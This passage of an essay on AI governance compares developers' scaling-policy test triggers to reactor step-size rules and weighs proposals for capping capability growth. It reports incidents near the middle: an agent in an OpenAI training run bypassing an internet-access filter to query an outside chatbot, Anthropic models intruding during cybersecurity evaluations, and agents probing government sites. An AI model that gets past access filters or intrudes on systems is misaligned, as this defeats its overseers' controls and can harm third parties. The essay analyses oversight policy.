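Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, contained a step-size rule like those reactor operators follow. The company promised to test a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a new method that gets the same result from half the compute counts as a doubling.

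The policy also aimed to set the warning level a sixfold increase in effective compute below the danger level. A model that barely passed one test could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and would still need another 1.5-fold increase to reach the danger level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, used a smaller step, calling for new tests after any more than twofold increase in effective compute or any major algorithmic breakthrough.

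On the trends given earlier, effective compute would grow about 32-fold a year. Anthropic's rule would then require a test about every five months and OpenAI's about every ten weeks. At the average pace of Epoch's index, a fourfold step adds 5.6 points, almost as much as the step to o1, so the original Anthropic step was not especially small.

Effective compute is also hard to calculate when methods change. The method behind the first reasoning models, for example, was worth roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A developer can estimate such a figure only after testing the new model, which makes it a poor trigger for testing.

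In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but applied it to areas relevant to particular risks, and lengthened the interval for fine-tuning improvements from three months to six. OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger in April 2025. Its revised framework covers models it plans to release and agents that are a substantial advance, even if only its own staff will use them. It also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. The trigger is now mainly a decision to deploy, together with a judgment about the size of the advance.

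In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. It also dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The equivalent rule for a reactor crew would be to stop adding fuel only if no other crew was close behind.

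### Proposals for new limits

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider limits on how far capabilities can increase within a given period. They don't propose a number or a scale. Such a limit could be one condition for continuing to develop or deploy AI, alongside safety measures such as monitoring automated research.

Compliance with a simple version would be hard to measure. If regulators used Epoch's index and allowed the recent pace of 14 points a year, a developer could gain 3.5 points a quarter. But Epoch's prediction interval for mid-November 2026 extends from 3.5 points below its trend line to about 6 above it, so an ordinary fluctuation could use up the quarter's allowance. A yearly limit would be easier to measure, but a developer could use all of it in one step.

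To measure the loop itself, governments would need information that only developers have. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report, in a standard form, how much of their research AI does and how quickly their algorithms become more efficient. Companies would also report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, because outsiders need that breakdown to estimate r.

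Under the proposals, independent evaluators could test a model before a company's own researchers start using it, or work inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at power plants. Governments could also prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in a data centre, which would be the nearest equivalent to a reactor's shutdown devices. Some automated research systems could run only on isolated networks. Like the columns at Tokaimura, isolation limits the harm from a mistake even if nobody notices it in time.

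In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord proposes reporting generation times, particularly for pre-training and for post-training that rewards a model for answers a computer can check. He also mentions monthly speed limits on capability and enforced pauses at set capability levels, but only as forms that restrictions could take, and he doesn't develop or endorse either.

OpenAI has called for developers to make a safety case before continuing large reinforcement-learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful attempts. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This requirement is closer to Fermi's practice than a test before release is, because the developer would have to justify the next stage of training before starting it. But the strength of the check would depend on who judges the argument and whether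 that person can refuse to let training continue.

### What developers did when warned

OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra, paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations after discovering intrusions by its own models, and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

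*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25, according to the same report, OpenAI had announced a much wider pause, covering other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer.

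These pauses are good evidence that developers can stop, even during a costly run and under heavy competition, but weaker evidence that they can take measured steps. Both companies reacted to what their agents had done, whereas Fermi's team decided in advance when to stop and what to measure. Neither company is known to have paused because capability, or the pace of its research, had risen by more than a set amount. The companies also chose for themselves when to resume, and by November OpenAI had released another flagship model.

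### Steps without a known threshold

A nuclear experimenter can predict the critical point from one measure, the neutron count, but an AI developer has several measures that can move differently: benchmark scores, training loss, the share of research that AI does, and estimates of r. None of these has an agreed value at which research becomes self-sustaining, so the developer can't use the half-distance rule, which requires a predicted distance to that point.

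One reply is that small steps limit the size of a surprise even when nobody knows where the threshold is. If each step raises k by at most 0.05, the step that crosses the threshold of 1 can't leave k above 1.05, whereas a step of 0.4 could leave it as high as 1.4. Suppose, for illustration, that k then stays at that level and each trip round the loop multiplies the pace of progress by k. The pace would grow by at most 5% per trip after the small step, but by as much as 40% after the large one.

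| k after the step | Trips to a tenfold pace | With three-month loops | With three-day loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 47 | almost 12 years | under 5 months |
| 1.4 | 7 | under 2 years | 3 weeks |

The reply holds for slow loops, since a small overshoot would leave years to notice and respond. If each loop takes only a few days, even a small overshoot would leave only months. A limit on step size is therefore much less useful without reports of generation times, so Ord's modest proposal is more valuable than it first appears.

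The reply also assumes that the developer can limit k itself. In practice, the developer can limit only things that affect k, such as training compute or the number of researchers using a model, and k may jump even when those barely change. k jumped this way at Livermore, where one more ordinary step was followed by a shift inside the assembly. In AI, a new training method could have a similar effect.

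A developer has the most control over who uses a new model. Suppose a model would raise k from 0.8 to 1.2 if every researcher adopted it. If the effect is proportional, giving it to a quarter of them would raise k only to about 0.9. The developer could then compare those researchers' work with that of colleagues still using the old model, and withdraw the new one if the difference was alarming.

Unlike Fermi, however, the developer couldn't wait for the full effect. At a k of 0.9, the pace takes about 22 trips round the loop to get close to its new level, which is five and a half years if each trip takes three months. A comparison lasting a few weeks would measure how much the model helps its users, and the developer would have to estimate the rest. The estimate would be rough, but the developer would have it before the whole company had switched to the model, which a test tied to public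 release doesn't guarantee.

### The costs of going step by step

Measurement takes time, and delay is a competitive disadvantage when rivals are close. A leading model typically keeps its position for about seven weeks, so a developer that held one back for four weeks of tests would give up more than half of its usual lead. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of this disadvantage. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they favoured pacing frontier development and promised to admit outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

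Delay can also harm people outside the industry. Chan and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and they ask policymakers to weigh the harm of delayed progress against the risks. They also warn that a government could abuse a badly designed mechanism, for instance by slowing research at every company except one it favours. A fixed limit on a published measure would leave officials less room for favouritism, but experts disagree about the measures, so somebody would still have to choose one.

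Small steps needn't make progress slow. Fermi's crews stopped to measure only once a day. A developer could likewise give a model to its researchers in stages while the next one trains. Measuring causes more delay when it takes longer than the step it checks, as it may if AI starts to speed up research. A long enough pause can also make the next step larger, because of the overhang described earlier.

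International competition is harder to manage, because one country's limit doesn't bind another's developers. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing tools to verify future agreements and sharing information about incidents in the meantime. The United States and China took a step toward this in September 2026, when the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two governments.

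The US government has nonetheless refused to slow development. On September 29, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026), a few days after saying the country would not be "putting on brakes". The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight.
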